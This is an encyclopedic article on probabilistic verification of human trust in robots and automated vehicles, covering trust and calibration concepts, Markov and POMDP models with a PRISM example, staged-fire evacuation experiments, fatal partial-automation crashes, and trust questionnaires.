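# Quantitative verification of trust in human-robot interaction

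## What trust in a robot is and what verifying it means

Quantitative verification of trust in human-robot interaction uses probabilistic models and algorithms to check statements about when people will rely on a robot. For example, suppose a car that is driving itself comes up behind a truck stopped in its lane. An alarm sounds, and the driver must either let the car change lanes around the truck or switch to manual and steer past it. *Planning for Automated Vehicles with Human Trust* (Sheng, Pakdamanian and colleagues, 2021) presents a route planner built around choices of this kind. In the paper's example, the car always handles the situation, but the driver does not know that and has to rely on an impression of what the car can do.

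A driver's impression of a car's ability can be too low or too high. A driver who takes over from a capable car loses the benefit of having one, and a driver who relies on an incapable car to avoid a truck may hit the truck. Identifying the mistake requires separate terms for the driver's impression, the car's actual ability and the driver's actions.

### Trust, trustworthiness and reliance

In work on verification, trust is a person's subjective assessment that a robot will do a given task, which may lead the person to rely on it. This definition closely follows the wording in *Reasoning about Cognitive Trust in Stochastic Multiagent Systems* (Huang, Kwiatkowska and Olejnik, 2019). Trustworthiness is how well the robot actually does the task, regardless of what anyone believes. Reliance is the observable act of leaving the task to the robot.

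The idea comes from research on organisations. In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another's actions, in the expectation that the other will do something important, whether or not anyone can monitor or control them. This willingness to take a risk is different from actually taking it, and also from cooperation. An employee may work smoothly with a colleague he distrusts because a powerful manager would punish the colleague for any harm. Predictability is not enough for trust either. If a boss always punishes people who bring bad news, employees can predict the punishment and so won't risk bringing him any.

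On this account, one person's trust in another depends on the other's perceived ability, benevolence and integrity, and on the truster's general propensity to trust. Mayer and colleagues call the three qualities factors of trustworthiness, but they mean trustworthiness as the truster perceives it. An engineer who asks whether a car is trustworthy wants to know how often it actually gets round stopped trucks. Defining over-trust requires keeping these two senses separate.

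Benevolence and integrity are also awkward words for a car. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of earlier research, mapped them onto properties that a machine can have: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how its algorithms work and whether they suit the situation) and purpose (what its designers built it for). The review also borrowed a framework from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions become behaviour if circumstances allow. Willingness is an intention in this framework, but Lee and See treated trust as an attitude, one step earlier, because workload, awareness of the situation and confidence in one's own skill also affect what a person does. An operator can trust an automatic controller, intend to use it, and still run out of time to switch it on.

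A sensor on the steering wheel can record a driver's reliance on the car but not the driver's trust in it. Verifying trust from such data requires a model that infers trust from reliance and accounts for drivers taking over for reasons other than low trust.

### Calibration and its failures

Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the robot's trustworthiness. Lee and See show it on a graph of trust against the automation's capability. Trust matches capability along the diagonal. Points above the diagonal represent over-trust, where trust exceeds what the machine can do, and points below it represent under-trust, which Lee and See call distrust.

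They add two properties that a single comparison of trust with capability would miss. Resolution is how finely trust separates different levels of capability. A driver's resolution is poor if they expect one car to avoid 80% of obstacles and another to avoid 85%, when the cars actually avoid 50% and 99%. Specificity is how closely trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A driver whose trust has high functional specificity may trust a car more to stop for pedestrians than to change lanes. If their trust has high temporal specificity, it drops when heavy rain blinds the sensors and recovers when the rain ends.

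Trust can be well calibrated on average even when its specificity is low. Suppose a driver expects the car to handle nine in ten incidents of any kind, but it handles every oncoming truck and only eight in ten obstacles. If the car meets trucks and obstacles equally often, the driver's trust is exactly right on average but too high for obstacles.

Over-trust and under-trust are states of mind. For the behaviour that goes with them, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) used the terms misuse and disuse. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which can lead to lapses in monitoring, and disuse is the neglect or underuse of automation. They used a third term, abuse, for designers and managers automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. They found that false alarms are a common cause of disuse, and that they often occur because designers ignore how rare the danger is.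 For example, suppose a warning system catches 99% of obstacles and goes off wrongly on 1% of clear stretches of road. If one stretch in a thousand has an obstacle, about ten alarms in eleven are false, so a driver who learns to ignore them is responding to experience.

*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) describes calibrated trust in automated driving as shown by the absence of both misuse and disuse. Lee and See's view seems safer, since they hold that inappropriate reliance depends only partly on how well trust matches capability. An exhausted driver may let a car drive even though he rightly thinks it drives poorly, and a driver who enjoys driving may take over from a car he rightly thinks is excellent.

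### Trust as a structure of beliefs

In *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* (2000), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone hold that trust is always relative to a goal and consists mainly of beliefs about whoever is to achieve it. The competence belief is that the other is able to do the task. The disposition belief is that the other will actually do it. The dependence belief is that the truster needs the other for the task, or is at least better off relying on the other than not. The driver behind the truck, for example, would believe that the car can change lanes, that it will do so here rather than stop dead, and that letting it do so is the better option. Huang and colleagues base their formal logic on this account of trust.

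When the trustee has a mind, disposition becomes willingness, and the truster also needs beliefs about whether the trustee intends the action, will stick to it and is confident of managing it. A car has no will in that sense, but Castelfranchi and Falcone's account still allows for trust in it, because only the truster must be a cognitive agent. Their *Principles of trust for MAS* (multi-agent systems) starts from reliance on objects and tools as the most basic, non-social form of trust, and *Trust* (Castelfranchi and Falcone, 2020) also includes instruments and technologies.

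They calculate the degree of trust by multiplying the strengths of three beliefs: that circumstances give the trusted party the opportunity to act, that it has the ability, and that it will act. If the driver is 95% sure that the next lane is clear enough, 90% sure that the car can make the manoeuvre and 98% sure that it will attempt it, the degree of trust is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.98, or about 0.84. Multiplying assumes that the three beliefs are independent, which is doubtful in practice, since a driver who sees the car hesitate may become less sure both that it can make the manoeuvre and that it will attempt it.

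The economist Oliver Williamson argued roughly that, in commerce, trust should just be called probability, because talk of trust adds nothing to the calculation of risk. Castelfranchi and Falcone concede that he would be right if trust were only subjective probability, but they argue that it also matters what the probability is based on. Two drivers might both put a car's chance of success at 0.6, one because of fog and the other because of doubts about its software. The first needs better conditions, while the second needs a better car or better evidence about this one. Castelfranchi and Falcone add that people may decide differently in the two cases even though the odds are equal. It is hard to dispute that the two cases need different remedies, but the claim about decisions is empirical, and they support it with examples rather than data.

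The degree of trust does not settle the decision either. In Castelfranchi and Falcone's model, the truster also has a risk threshold and may refuse a bet because the possible damage is intolerable, however unlikely it is and however large the gain. They count someone as over-confident if he rates the other too highly, but also if he rates the other correctly and accepts too much risk. The second person is on the diagonal of Lee and See's graph. Better information about the car would correct too high a rating but not the acceptance of too much risk.

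Computer science also uses the word "trust" in other ways, which Huang and colleagues sort into three kinds. Credentials-based trust is used in security, where a system grants access to a user who presents a password or certificate. Experience-based trust is a value that one agent computes for another from their past dealings, as in the reputation scores of online marketplaces. Cognitive trust, the kind at issue with the driver, is a person's own judgement, based on preferences, goals, past dealings, hearsay, stereotypes and reasoning. A car with a valid safety certificate and a record of 10,000 clean trips has the first two kinds of trust, but its driver may still lack cognitive trust in it and grab the wheel.

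### Three things that "verifying trust" can mean

A proof presented as being about trust in the car may be a proof that the car is reliable, for instance that it hits an obstacle on fewer than one approach in a million. This is ordinary safety verification, applied to a model that includes the car and its surroundings but not the driver.

A different kind of proof concerns the person's trust as a model represents it. For example, it might show that a driver who starts out wary will, with probability at least 0.9, come to trust the car within ten incidents. This could be true even of a dangerous car, because the proof doesn't address whether the car deserves that trust. The wording of such results can be confusing. *Cognitive reasoning and trust in human-robot interactions (2017)*, an overview of a logic for stating trust, gives the example of an agent with "99% trust in agent B's ability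 or willingness" to do a task. The 99% measures the first agent's belief, and agent B's actual success rate may be anything.

The third possible claim is that the driver's trust matches the car's reliability. For example, the claim might be that the probability of the driver relying on the car in conditions where it is likely to fail stays below 0.05. Proving this requires a model of the car, a model of the driver and a link between them, because the driver's trust depends on what the car has done, and the risks the car faces depend on when the driver takes over. Proving either of the other two claims is not enough to prove this one. For instance, a nearly perfect car passes the first test, but a suspicious driver will still underuse it.

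All three are proofs about models. Engineers can often check the model of the car against test logs, but the numbers in the model of the driver come from experiments on a limited group of people. The result applies to other drivers only to the extent that those numbers do.

### Models of chance and choice

The simplest model in this work is the Markov chain. It has a finite set of states, a starting state, probabilities for moving from each state to the next, and labels that mark what is true in each state. The next state depends only on the present one. *Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery (2025)* provides real numbers for a chain with two states, high trust and low trust. After a successful delivery, people with high trust kept it with probability 1, and people with low trust moved to high trust with probability 0.21. If every delivery succeeds, someone who starts with low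 trust still has low trust after n deliveries with probability 0.79 to the power n, which is 0.31 after five deliveries and 0.09 after ten. For someone whose trust is still low, the tenth success has the same 0.21 chance of raising it as the first.

A Markov decision process (MDP) adds a choice of actions. In each state an agent picks an action, which determines the probabilities of moving to each possible next state. A policy is a rule for picking actions. In the delivery study, the robot could respond to a failure in several ways. After a detailed explanation, high trust stayed high with probability 0.83 and low trust recovered with probability 0.10. After a denial, high trust stayed high with probability 0.88, because people attributed the failure to something else, but low trust never recovered. If a person's trust starts high and the robot fails twice in a row, trust ends high with probability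 0.71 if the robot always explains and 0.77 if it always denies. The best policy is to deny while trust is high and explain once it is low, which raises the probability to 0.79.

This policy is best only for keeping trust high. The robot has just failed twice, and a person who still trusts it because of a denial may well be over-trusting it. A planner that maximises trust can therefore choose the opposite action from one that seeks calibration.

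The MDP also assumes that the robot can observe which state the person is in. A partially observable MDP, or POMDP, drops that assumption and adds a set of observations and the probability of each observation in each hidden state. In the planner of Sheng and colleagues, the car's position and the type of incident are observable, but the driver's trust is hidden. The only evidence of that trust is ratings on a seven-point scale, which the model treats as noisy.

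Since the agent cannot know the hidden state, it works with a belief state, a probability distribution over the states that remain possible. Say the delivery robot starts with even odds that the person's trust is high. A delivery succeeds. By the figures above, the chance of high trust is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.21, or about 0.61. Then the person chooses to make the next delivery by manual control. Suppose, to have some numbers, that people do this 20% of the time when their trust is high and 70% of the time when it is low. Bayes' rule brings the probability of high trust down to 0.30. Had the person sent the robot out again, it would have risen to 0.80. In general the new belief in a state s′ is proportional to

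δ(o | s′, a) × Σ T(s′ | s, a) b(s),

where b is the old belief, T gives the chance of moving from s to s′ under action a, δ gives the chance of the observation o in s′, and the sum runs over all the old states s.

This calculation does not guarantee that the hidden variable is trust. The variable is whatever best explains the pattern of takeovers, and the modeller labels it trust. *When To Seek Help (2024)* points out that most work of this type never directly justifies the label. Its own model estimates the hidden state from behaviour alone, and the estimates corresponded to the levels of trust that participants reported in surveys. This is good support for the label in that experiment, but a new task would need its own check.

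### Formulas, and what a model checker does with them

Temporal logic is a formal language for statements about what happens over time. Its basic operators include F for "eventually", G for "always" and U for "until", so "F fail" is true of any run of the system in which a failure occurs at some point. A probabilistic temporal logic adds a bound on the probability that such a statement is true. For example, `P<0.1 [ F fail ]`, from a VTSA'10 Summer School slide (2010), is true if the runs that contain a failure have a total probability below 0.1. The claim about the driver can be written the same way, as `P<0.05 [ F (rely & unfit) ]`, where "rely" labels the states in which the driver leaves the task to the car and "unfit" labels those in which the car is likely to fail.

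A probabilistic model checker is a program that takes in a model and a formula of this kind and works out whether the formula holds. PRISM is a widely used one, and *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning (2025)* names Storm as another. The user writes the model as a list of commands, each with a condition and the possible changes with their probabilities. The trust chain for successful deliveries takes a few lines:

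```
dtmc
module person
  trust : [0..1] init 0;
  [] trust=0 -> 0.21:(trust'=1) + 0.79:(trust'=0);
  [] trust=1 -> true;
endmodule
label "high" = trust=1;
```

The first line declares a discrete-time Markov chain, and the variable is 0 for low trust and 1 for high. The user can then request a number or a true-or-false verdict. The query `P=? [ F<=10 "high" ]` computes the probability of reaching high trust within ten deliveries, which is about 0.905. The formula `P>=0.9 [ F<=10 "high" ]` is therefore true, but it would be false for nine deliveries, where the probability is 0.88. When a formula is false, some checkers can also supply a counterexample, which is a set of runs that together violate the bound.

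In an MDP, the probability of an outcome depends on the policy, so the checker computes the lowest and highest values over all policies. For the robot that fails twice, the probability that trust ends high is between 0.69 and 0.79, whatever mixture of explanation and denial it uses. The checker can also return the policy that achieves the best value, so verification can be used for planning.

These answers are exact for the model, up to numerical error, because the calculation covers every state the model can reach, whereas a simulation would estimate them from a sample of runs. Their accuracy still depends on the 0.21 used in the model as the chance that one success wins over a wary person. If the true chance were 0.15, the probability of high trust within ten deliveries would be 0.80, and the formula just found to be true would be false.

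## How over-trust and under-trust have led to failures

In the delivery model described above, a failure can lower a person's trust from high to low. Experiments with people only partly support this. Some people follow a robot they just watched get lost, and others reject a machine that makes half as many mistakes as they do.

### A robot guide in a staged fire

*Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), by Paul Robinette and colleagues at the Georgia Institute of Technology, provides the best-known evidence of over-trust in a robot. Volunteers came to an office building expecting only to follow a robot to a conference room, fill out a survey and read a magazine article. A hidden researcher controlled the robot, which guided half of the 26 volunteers in the main experiment well and the other half badly. According to R&D World, the bad guidance included trips to the wrong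 room, and the robot sometimes stopped moving.

The researchers then released artificial smoke and set off a fire alarm. When the volunteer opened the conference room door, the robot was standing in the smoke, now lit with red LEDs. According to the Georgia Tech Research Institute, where Robinette worked, the robot used its white arms to point to an exit at the back of the building. The volunteer had come in through a different doorway, which was marked with exit signs.

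All 26 volunteers followed the robot, including the 13 who had seen it guide badly a few minutes earlier. The result is striking, but the sample is small. Even if one person in five would refuse to follow a robot they had seen guide badly, there would be about a 5% chance that all 13 would follow it.

The team then tested 16 more volunteers with worse robots. For five of them, the robot broke down on the way to the conference room and the experimenter said so. All five still followed it in the emergency. When the alarm sounded for another five, the robot was still where it had broken down, and four of them followed its directions. For the last six, the robot pointed to a dark room with furniture blocking the way in. Two of them tried to go in, two stood beside the robot until the experimenter fetched them, and two left the way they had come.

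### Trust, obedience or lack of alternatives

People who follow a robot are relying on it, but they may do so for reasons other than trust. Having nowhere else to go is a weak explanation for why the volunteers followed the robot, because they had walked in through a marked door a few minutes earlier, and two of the six sent to the dark room used that door.

Obedience is harder to rule out. At the start, the experimenter had told everyone to follow the robot, and nobody withdrew the instruction. The robot was called an "Emergency Guide Robot", as AFCEA reports, so a volunteer could reasonably think that the building's managers had put it there for fires. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that the robot may have become an authority figure. *The Development of Overtrust*, a later psychological analysis, adds that people in danger may shift responsibility for a decision onto the robot.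 Someone who does this may not have any view of the robot's ability.

Most of the volunteers said afterwards that following the robot meant they trusted it. This is some evidence of trust, although people explaining what they have just done may well pick a flattering reason. Some may also have guessed that the fire was staged, in which case they would have seen no danger in following the robot.

A cleaner test gives people another source of guidance that disagrees with the robot. *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* (Wagner, 2021) describes a virtual experiment in which a robot offered to take participants to an exit on the right, while some of them saw a crowd running to the left. Significantly more people followed a robot that travelled with them all the way than followed a series of stationary robots that each pointed to the next. *Modeling Evacuee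 Behavior for Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (2023) reports that in other simulations by the same research group, people often went with the crowd despite the robot's suggestions. So people do not obey a robot unconditionally, at least in simulations.

The 2016 experiment therefore shows misuse more clearly than over-trust. People relied on a robot with a bad record when they had a safer option, and their reasons probably differed. A model that predicts reliance from trust alone would have to assign high trust to all 13 volunteers whose robot had guided them badly, even though some of them may just have been doing as they were told.

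### Later experiments, and the difference a real robot makes

Recent work suggests that a robot's physical presence changes what people base their trust on. *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026) compared people working with robot teammates in real and virtual settings. In interviews, participants in the real setting based their trust on being near the robots and watching them directly. One mostly trusted the robots because "they're in the room, physically." Participants in the virtual setting talked about outcomes instead.

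Two studies examined trust in robots that may be wrong. In *Who Should I Believe?* (2025), a family healthcare robot contradicted a person's memory, and participants were more likely to believe the robot. They most often explained the conflict by supposing that the person had misremembered or overlooked something. Many of those who suspected a malfunction or interference by a third party were still likely to follow the robot's recommendation. In *Cognitive Trust in HRI: "Pay Attention to Me and I'll Trust You Even if You are Wrong"* (2025), participants took turns with a robot in an outdoor search for cubes, then solved a set of puzzles after seeing the robot's recommended answer to each. Nobody told them how well they or the robot had done, so they could check the robot's answers only against their own reasoning.

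*Characterizing Evacuee Behavior During a Robot-Guided Evacuation* (2023) comes closest to repeating the staged fire. The researchers set off a smoke alarm on unsuspecting subjects, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant and less familiar exit. The study ran 112 subjects, comparing individuals with groups and two approaches to robot design, and 95.28% of participants followed the robot. This supports the finding that people will follow a robot away from a familiar exit, but gives much less support to the more surprising finding that they will do so after watching the robot fail.

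An earlier virtual experiment gives evidence against that finding. In *The Effect of Robot Performance on Human-Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, Robinette, Wagner and Howard (2015) recruited people online to find their way out of a simulated office building within a time limit. Before each of two rounds, participants chose whether to have a robot guide. Some robots were fast, some were slow and some failed. After poor guidance, 53% of people reported less trust, compared with 50% in a version with a simulated emergency. Reported trust also correlated fairly well with the choice to use the robot (0.745).

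The maze and the staged fire differ in too many ways for a comparison to show which difference matters. The maze players saw a robot on a screen and decided in advance and in comfort, while the volunteers in the fire met a robot in a corridor, had a few seconds to decide, and could smell smoke. *The Development of Overtrust* favours danger as the explanation, but the interviews from 2026 make physical presence at least as plausible. This matters for models of trust because a drop in reliance measured in an online game may be much larger than the drop in a real building.

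### Drivers and partial automation

Over-reliance has also contributed to deaths on the road. On the night of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 74.7 mph hit a stationary Honda in the centre lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford's driver was using BlueCruise, a hands-free system that steers and controls speed while the driver must still watch the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (NTSB, 2026).

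The road was lit, and the driver had a clear line of sight for 1,300 feet, or about 12 seconds at that speed. A driver ahead of him had seen the Honda and changed lanes. The Ford's monitoring camera had detected him looking away for at least five seconds at a time, and the car had alerted him 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. In the last five seconds he looked mainly at the central screen, which would have been showing the way to a charging station. He glanced at the windscreen three times, for at most 0.4 seconds in total, although another passage of the NTSB's report gives about one second. Neither he nor the car braked or steered away. Throughout those five seconds the monitoring system classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence.

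The car's collision-avoidance systems probably could not have handled approaching a stationary vehicle at motorway speed in the dark. The driver was therefore relying on the car in conditions where it was likely to fail. The formula `P<0.05 [ F (rely & unfit) ]` is meant to keep the probability of this event below 0.05. The NTSB attributed the driver's failure to respond to distraction by the screen and over-reliance on the automation.

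The evidence that the driver relied on the system is stronger than the evidence that he trusted it. He refused an NTSB interview, and he had told Ford that he was definitely paying attention to the road. Investigators inferred over-reliance from his long glances away, the two earlier alerts and signs that he understood what the system could and couldn't do. The inference is reasonable, but a driver who was merely distracted by the navigation screen might have left much the same record.

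A second BlueCruise crash, in Philadelphia eight days later, killed two people and is even harder to interpret because over-reliance was combined with drunk driving and speeding. The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at roughly twice the legal standard for impairment. She was going 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone and was probably using a phone held in front of her, so the camera recorded her eyes as facing forward. The NTSB's probable cause lists alcohol first, possibly made worse by cannabis, followed by distraction due to over-reliance and misuse.

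The NTSB held its board meeting on both crashes on 31 March 2026. It criticised Ford's monitoring system because a brief glance at the road reset the distraction timer, and it asked the US Department of Transportation for guidelines on designing partial automation that keeps drivers engaged. The NTSB can only recommend such changes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which can order recalls, opened its own investigation of BlueCruise in January 2025, according to WardsAuto.

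A jury has also had to divide blame between Tesla and a driver who relied on its Autopilot system. In April 2019, a man using Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, bent down to look for his dropped phone. His car went through an intersection at about 62 mph, killing a 22-year-old woman and badly injuring her boyfriend. In August 2025, a federal jury put 33% of the blame on Tesla and awarded $243 million. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, the jury decided that Autopilot's design and rollout had helped enable the driver's inattention. The driver had admitted that he was wrong to be distracted, and Tesla maintained that its technology had nothing to do with the crash (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026, the judge refused to overturn the verdict, finding that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, 2026).

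The case was still under appeal in July 2026, when the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or reduce the punitive damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026). Tesla has since settled a case over a fatal 2023 Autopilot crash into a parked fire truck, avoiding a jury trial (Lambert, 2026). The Florida verdict shows that a jury may hold a manufacturer partly responsible for reliance that the driver himself admits was a mistake, though it doesn't establish how much he trusted his car.

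### Refusing a better machine

Under-trust rarely leaves as clear a record as over-trust, because a machine that nobody uses has no crash to investigate. A partial exception is the collision near Chase, Maryland, in January 1987, when Conrail locomotives ran past a stop signal into the path of a passenger train and 16 people died. Investigators found that someone had muffled the cab's warning whistle with tape. This disuse of a safety device had serious consequences, but the engineer had also been smoking marijuana, and people silence alarms out of annoyance as well as distrust.

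Experiments can measure the harm from refusing to rely on automation more cleanly. In *The Perceived Utility of Human and Automated Aids in a Visual Detection Task*, Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) had nearly 275 students across three experiments judge whether slides of terrain contained a camouflaged soldier. An automated aid gave its own answer, and in one experiment it made about half as many errors as the student. The students then chose whether their own answers or the aid's would determine their reward on ten randomly selected slides. About four in five of those who had learned that the aid was far better still chose their own answers. On average, that choice doubled the number of errors in the answers that determined their reward.

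Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) found a similar pattern with forecasts in *Algorithm Aversion*. In their first study, participants predicted business students' performance from admissions data and chose whether to tie their bonus to a statistical model's forecasts or to human ones. About two thirds of those who had not seen the model perform chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had, even though it had usually beaten the human forecasts. Across the studies that used this task, human forecasts had 15% to 29% more error than the model's. In another task, ranking US states by airline passengers, human forecasts had nearly twice as much error as the model's.

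*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from a person. Professional forecasters gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. Dietvorst and colleagues found that people lost confidence in a model faster than in a human who made the same mistake. The two studies are consistent if people expect a machine to be nearly perfect and then lose much of their trust in it after an ordinary mistake.

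All of these machines gave advice on a screen. The virtual maze is closer to robotics, but it is poor evidence of under-trust because a robot that guided badly in the first round always did so again in the second. People who turned down its help were right, and the half who reported no loss of trust seem more likely to have been mistaken.

A fair test would need a physical robot that does the task better than the participant, makes an occasional visible error, and lets the participant take over. There is strong evidence that people refuse better machines for forecasts and images, but without more such tests, extending that finding to robots is mostly a guess. The guess could easily be wrong, because the staged-fire experiment suggests that people forgive a robot in front of them more readily than one on a screen.

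### Causes of misplaced reliance

Trust in a machine depends on the order of its successes and failures as well as the number of each. In *Impact of Robot Failures and Feedback on Real-Time Trust*, Desai and colleagues (2013) had participants operate a real robot that could drive itself or hand over control, and made it unreliable at different points in the run. Early unreliability reduced trust in a way that didn't show up in questionnaires at the end of the run. A robot that errs on its first day may therefore face more disuse than an equally reliable robot that errs on its tenth. The staged fire is an exception, since the robot's first act there was a failure.

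People are bad at noticing rare events. The NTSB cites a laboratory study in which hazards appeared in 1% of short driving clips, and viewers missed 57% of the sudden, obvious ones. In similar work with hazards in half of the clips, viewers could reach 80% accuracy after seeing less than half a second of video. Making a car more reliable therefore also makes its remaining failures harder for the driver to catch, because they are rarer. These studies measured detection in video, so they show how over-reliance could become dangerous, but not that it occurs.

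**Workload.** In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had people do simulated flight tasks while an automated system monitored the engine gauges. When the system's reliability stayed constant, people caught about a third of its failures. When it varied, they caught about four fifths. The difference disappeared when monitoring was their only task. So the operators were able to catch the failures, but missed most of them when they had other work and the system seemed steady. The San Antonio driver was in a similar situation, with a map to read and a car that kept its lane.

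Looking away from the road is also dangerous when trust in automation is not a factor. In a driving simulator study that the NTSB cites, participants drove manually. Those who looked inside the car for more than 1.6 seconds took an average of two seconds to respond to a hazard and crashed more often, while those who looked away for less than 1.1 seconds did not crash.

**Automation bias** is the tendency to use a machine's output as a substitute for looking and thinking. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) measured both in a simulated flight task. When an automated aid failed to flag an event, participants using it responded correctly 59% of the time,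 compared with 97% for those who had only the instruments. Participants followed the aid's recommendation about two thirds of the time when the instruments contradicted it. The dark-room volunteers who tried to squeeze past the furniture appear to have made an error of commission with a physical robot, but there were only two of them.

*Effective Robot Evacuation Strategies in Emergencies* (2020) reviews research which found that politeness, speech and human-like faces tend to raise people's trust in a robot. These features don't make a robot better at finding an exit, so people will tend to over-trust a polite robot with poor navigation and may fail to use a plain one with excellent navigation. In the staged fire, the robot's lights, arms and name all suggested competence in emergencies, and the experiment did not vary them separately.

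Telling people why a machine errs can reduce disuse, but it can also lead to over-trust. In another study with the camouflaged soldiers, *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), Dzindolet and colleagues found that people who saw the aid make errors came to distrust it even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more, including when this was unwarranted. *Who Should I Believe?* found over-trust in the healthcare robot whether it communicated with high or low transparency. A general account of a machine's weaknesses may just make the machine seem honest. An explanation helps people calibrate their trust only if it lets them tell when the machine will fail.

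Some drivers overestimate what their cars can do. In a survey cited by the NTSB, 12% to 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partially automated car as fully self-driving. But correcting this belief may not be enough. For *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), Victor and colleagues put 76 drivers in highly reliable automated cars on a test track and eventually had the cars fail to avoid an obstacle. Twenty-one drivers crashed with their eyes on the obstacle because they expected the car to avoid it, even though some had received explicit instructions about the system's limits and reminders to supervise it.

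The NTSB came to a similar view from its own cases. It found that unfamiliarity with the system played no part in the two BlueCruise crashes or in its earlier investigations of partial automation, although it never learned how well the Philadelphia driver knew hers. Drivers may read the manual, but they are influenced more by the months they then spend in a car that handles almost everything. The NTSB therefore puts more faith in design than in warnings. One option it describes is shared steering, which keeps the car less precisely centred in its lane, so that drivers feel the imperfection and pay more attention.

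## How trust is measured

Investigators of the San Antonio crash knew a lot about what the driver did but very little about what he thought of his car. Researchers who model trust can learn more by asking people about their trust, watching what they do, or recording physiological signals. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) matches these measures to Mayer and colleagues' account of trust. Questionnaires measure how trustworthy a machine seems and the attitude of trust, while behaviour shows only the risk a person takes. Physiological signals might reveal the attitude without relying on introspection.

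### Questionnaires

Most studies measure trust with questionnaires. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that 89% of publications on trust in AI use them.

Bonnie Muir developed one of the oldest trust questionnaires still in use, in the 1990s, for operators of a simulated process plant. People rate how far they can predict the machine's behaviour, how far they can count on it to do its job, their faith that it will cope in future, and their overall trust in it, and researchers average the ratings. The questionnaire is short enough to repeat during a task. In *PPTP* (Guo, Fan and colleagues, 2025), participants built a structure with a robot arm and answered it after each block was placed. One weakness is that the predictability question can raise the score of a machine nobody should rely on, such as a robot that always gets stuck at the same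 door.

*Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) introduced what is now the most popular questionnaire. People rate twelve statements from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("extremely"). Five express distrust, such as "The system is deceptive", and seven express trust, such as "I am confident in the system". In the original data, ratings of trust and distrust were almost perfect opposites, with correlations around −0.95, so the developers treated them as two ends of one dimension. The usual score therefore reverses the five negative answers and averages all twelve. According to an expert review in the HRI Scale Database, the developers tested single words and did not report how they turned them into statements. It is unclear whether they tested the statements.

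Scharowski and colleagues tested whether trust and distrust need separate scores. They showed 1,485 people in the United States two videos each, one of an AI system working well and one of a system failing. In one video an automated car drove through a city without trouble, and in another it seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian at a crossing. A single trust score fitted people's answers badly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, and their correlation was only −0.70. With two scores, one standard index of misfit fell from 0.157 to 0.103, but the researchers wanted it below 0.06. They recommend using two scores but acknowledge that people may answer negatively worded statements differently just because of the wording.

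The choice of scoring rule affects any model that uses the scores. People who saw the car drive well gave it an average trust score of 4.10. Reversing the distrust items and averaging all twelve gives 4.52 for the same people. If a modeller counts anything above 4.3 as high trust, the average viewer has high trust only under the second rule. Under that rule, someone with no opinion who answers "not at all" to every statement gets 3.5, close to the middle of the scale, so the score can't distinguish a lack of opinion from moderate trust.

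Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues found in *Positive bias in the ‘Trust in Automated Systems Survey’?* that the Jian scale is skewed towards positive ratings. When the scale is used to check whether trust is calibrated, that bias would make over-trust look more common than it is and hide some under-trust.

*MDMT* (Ullman and Malle, 2019) presents the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, a questionnaire designed to measure people's trust in robots. People rate the robot from 0 to 7 on sixteen words or short phrases, which form four groups: reliable, capable, ethical and sincere. Each group's score is the average of its four items. Some items don't suit every robot, such as "has integrity" for a robot vacuum cleaner, so every item has a "Does Not Fit" option, which counts as a missing answer. A later version adds benevolence and has twenty items.

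In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?* (2021), participants marked questionnaire items such as "principled" as not applicable to robots in general, although overall trust scores held up. This is reassuring for average scores, but if a questionnaire doesn't let people skip such an item, they may choose a middle rating, which a model of one person's trust could still treat as a moderate opinion.

People also probably don't judge a robot on as many dimensions as the questionnaire has. Malle and Ullman (2023), in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)*, report that analyses typically find only two, performance and morality. The two can change separately. When a robot deliberately broke people's trust in *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023), moral trust fell significantly but performance trust did not. The contrast is weak, because the study had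 14 people and the p-value for performance was 0.07. The performance items are probably enough to measure trust in a car that has to get round a truck.

*Sensitivity of Trust Scales in the Face of Errors* compared the Jian scale, the MDMT and a single question, and found them equally sensitive to changes in trust. But scales can still disagree about levels of trust. In *Modeling Trust and Reliance with Wait Time in a Human-Robot Interaction* (2023), a human partner averaged higher than a robot on a single trust rating (3.66 against 3.30) but lower on the MDMT (3.31 against 3.87). These differences are small for groups of about 33 people, so the reversal may be noise, but it still shows that one scale is weak evidence of which partner people trust more.

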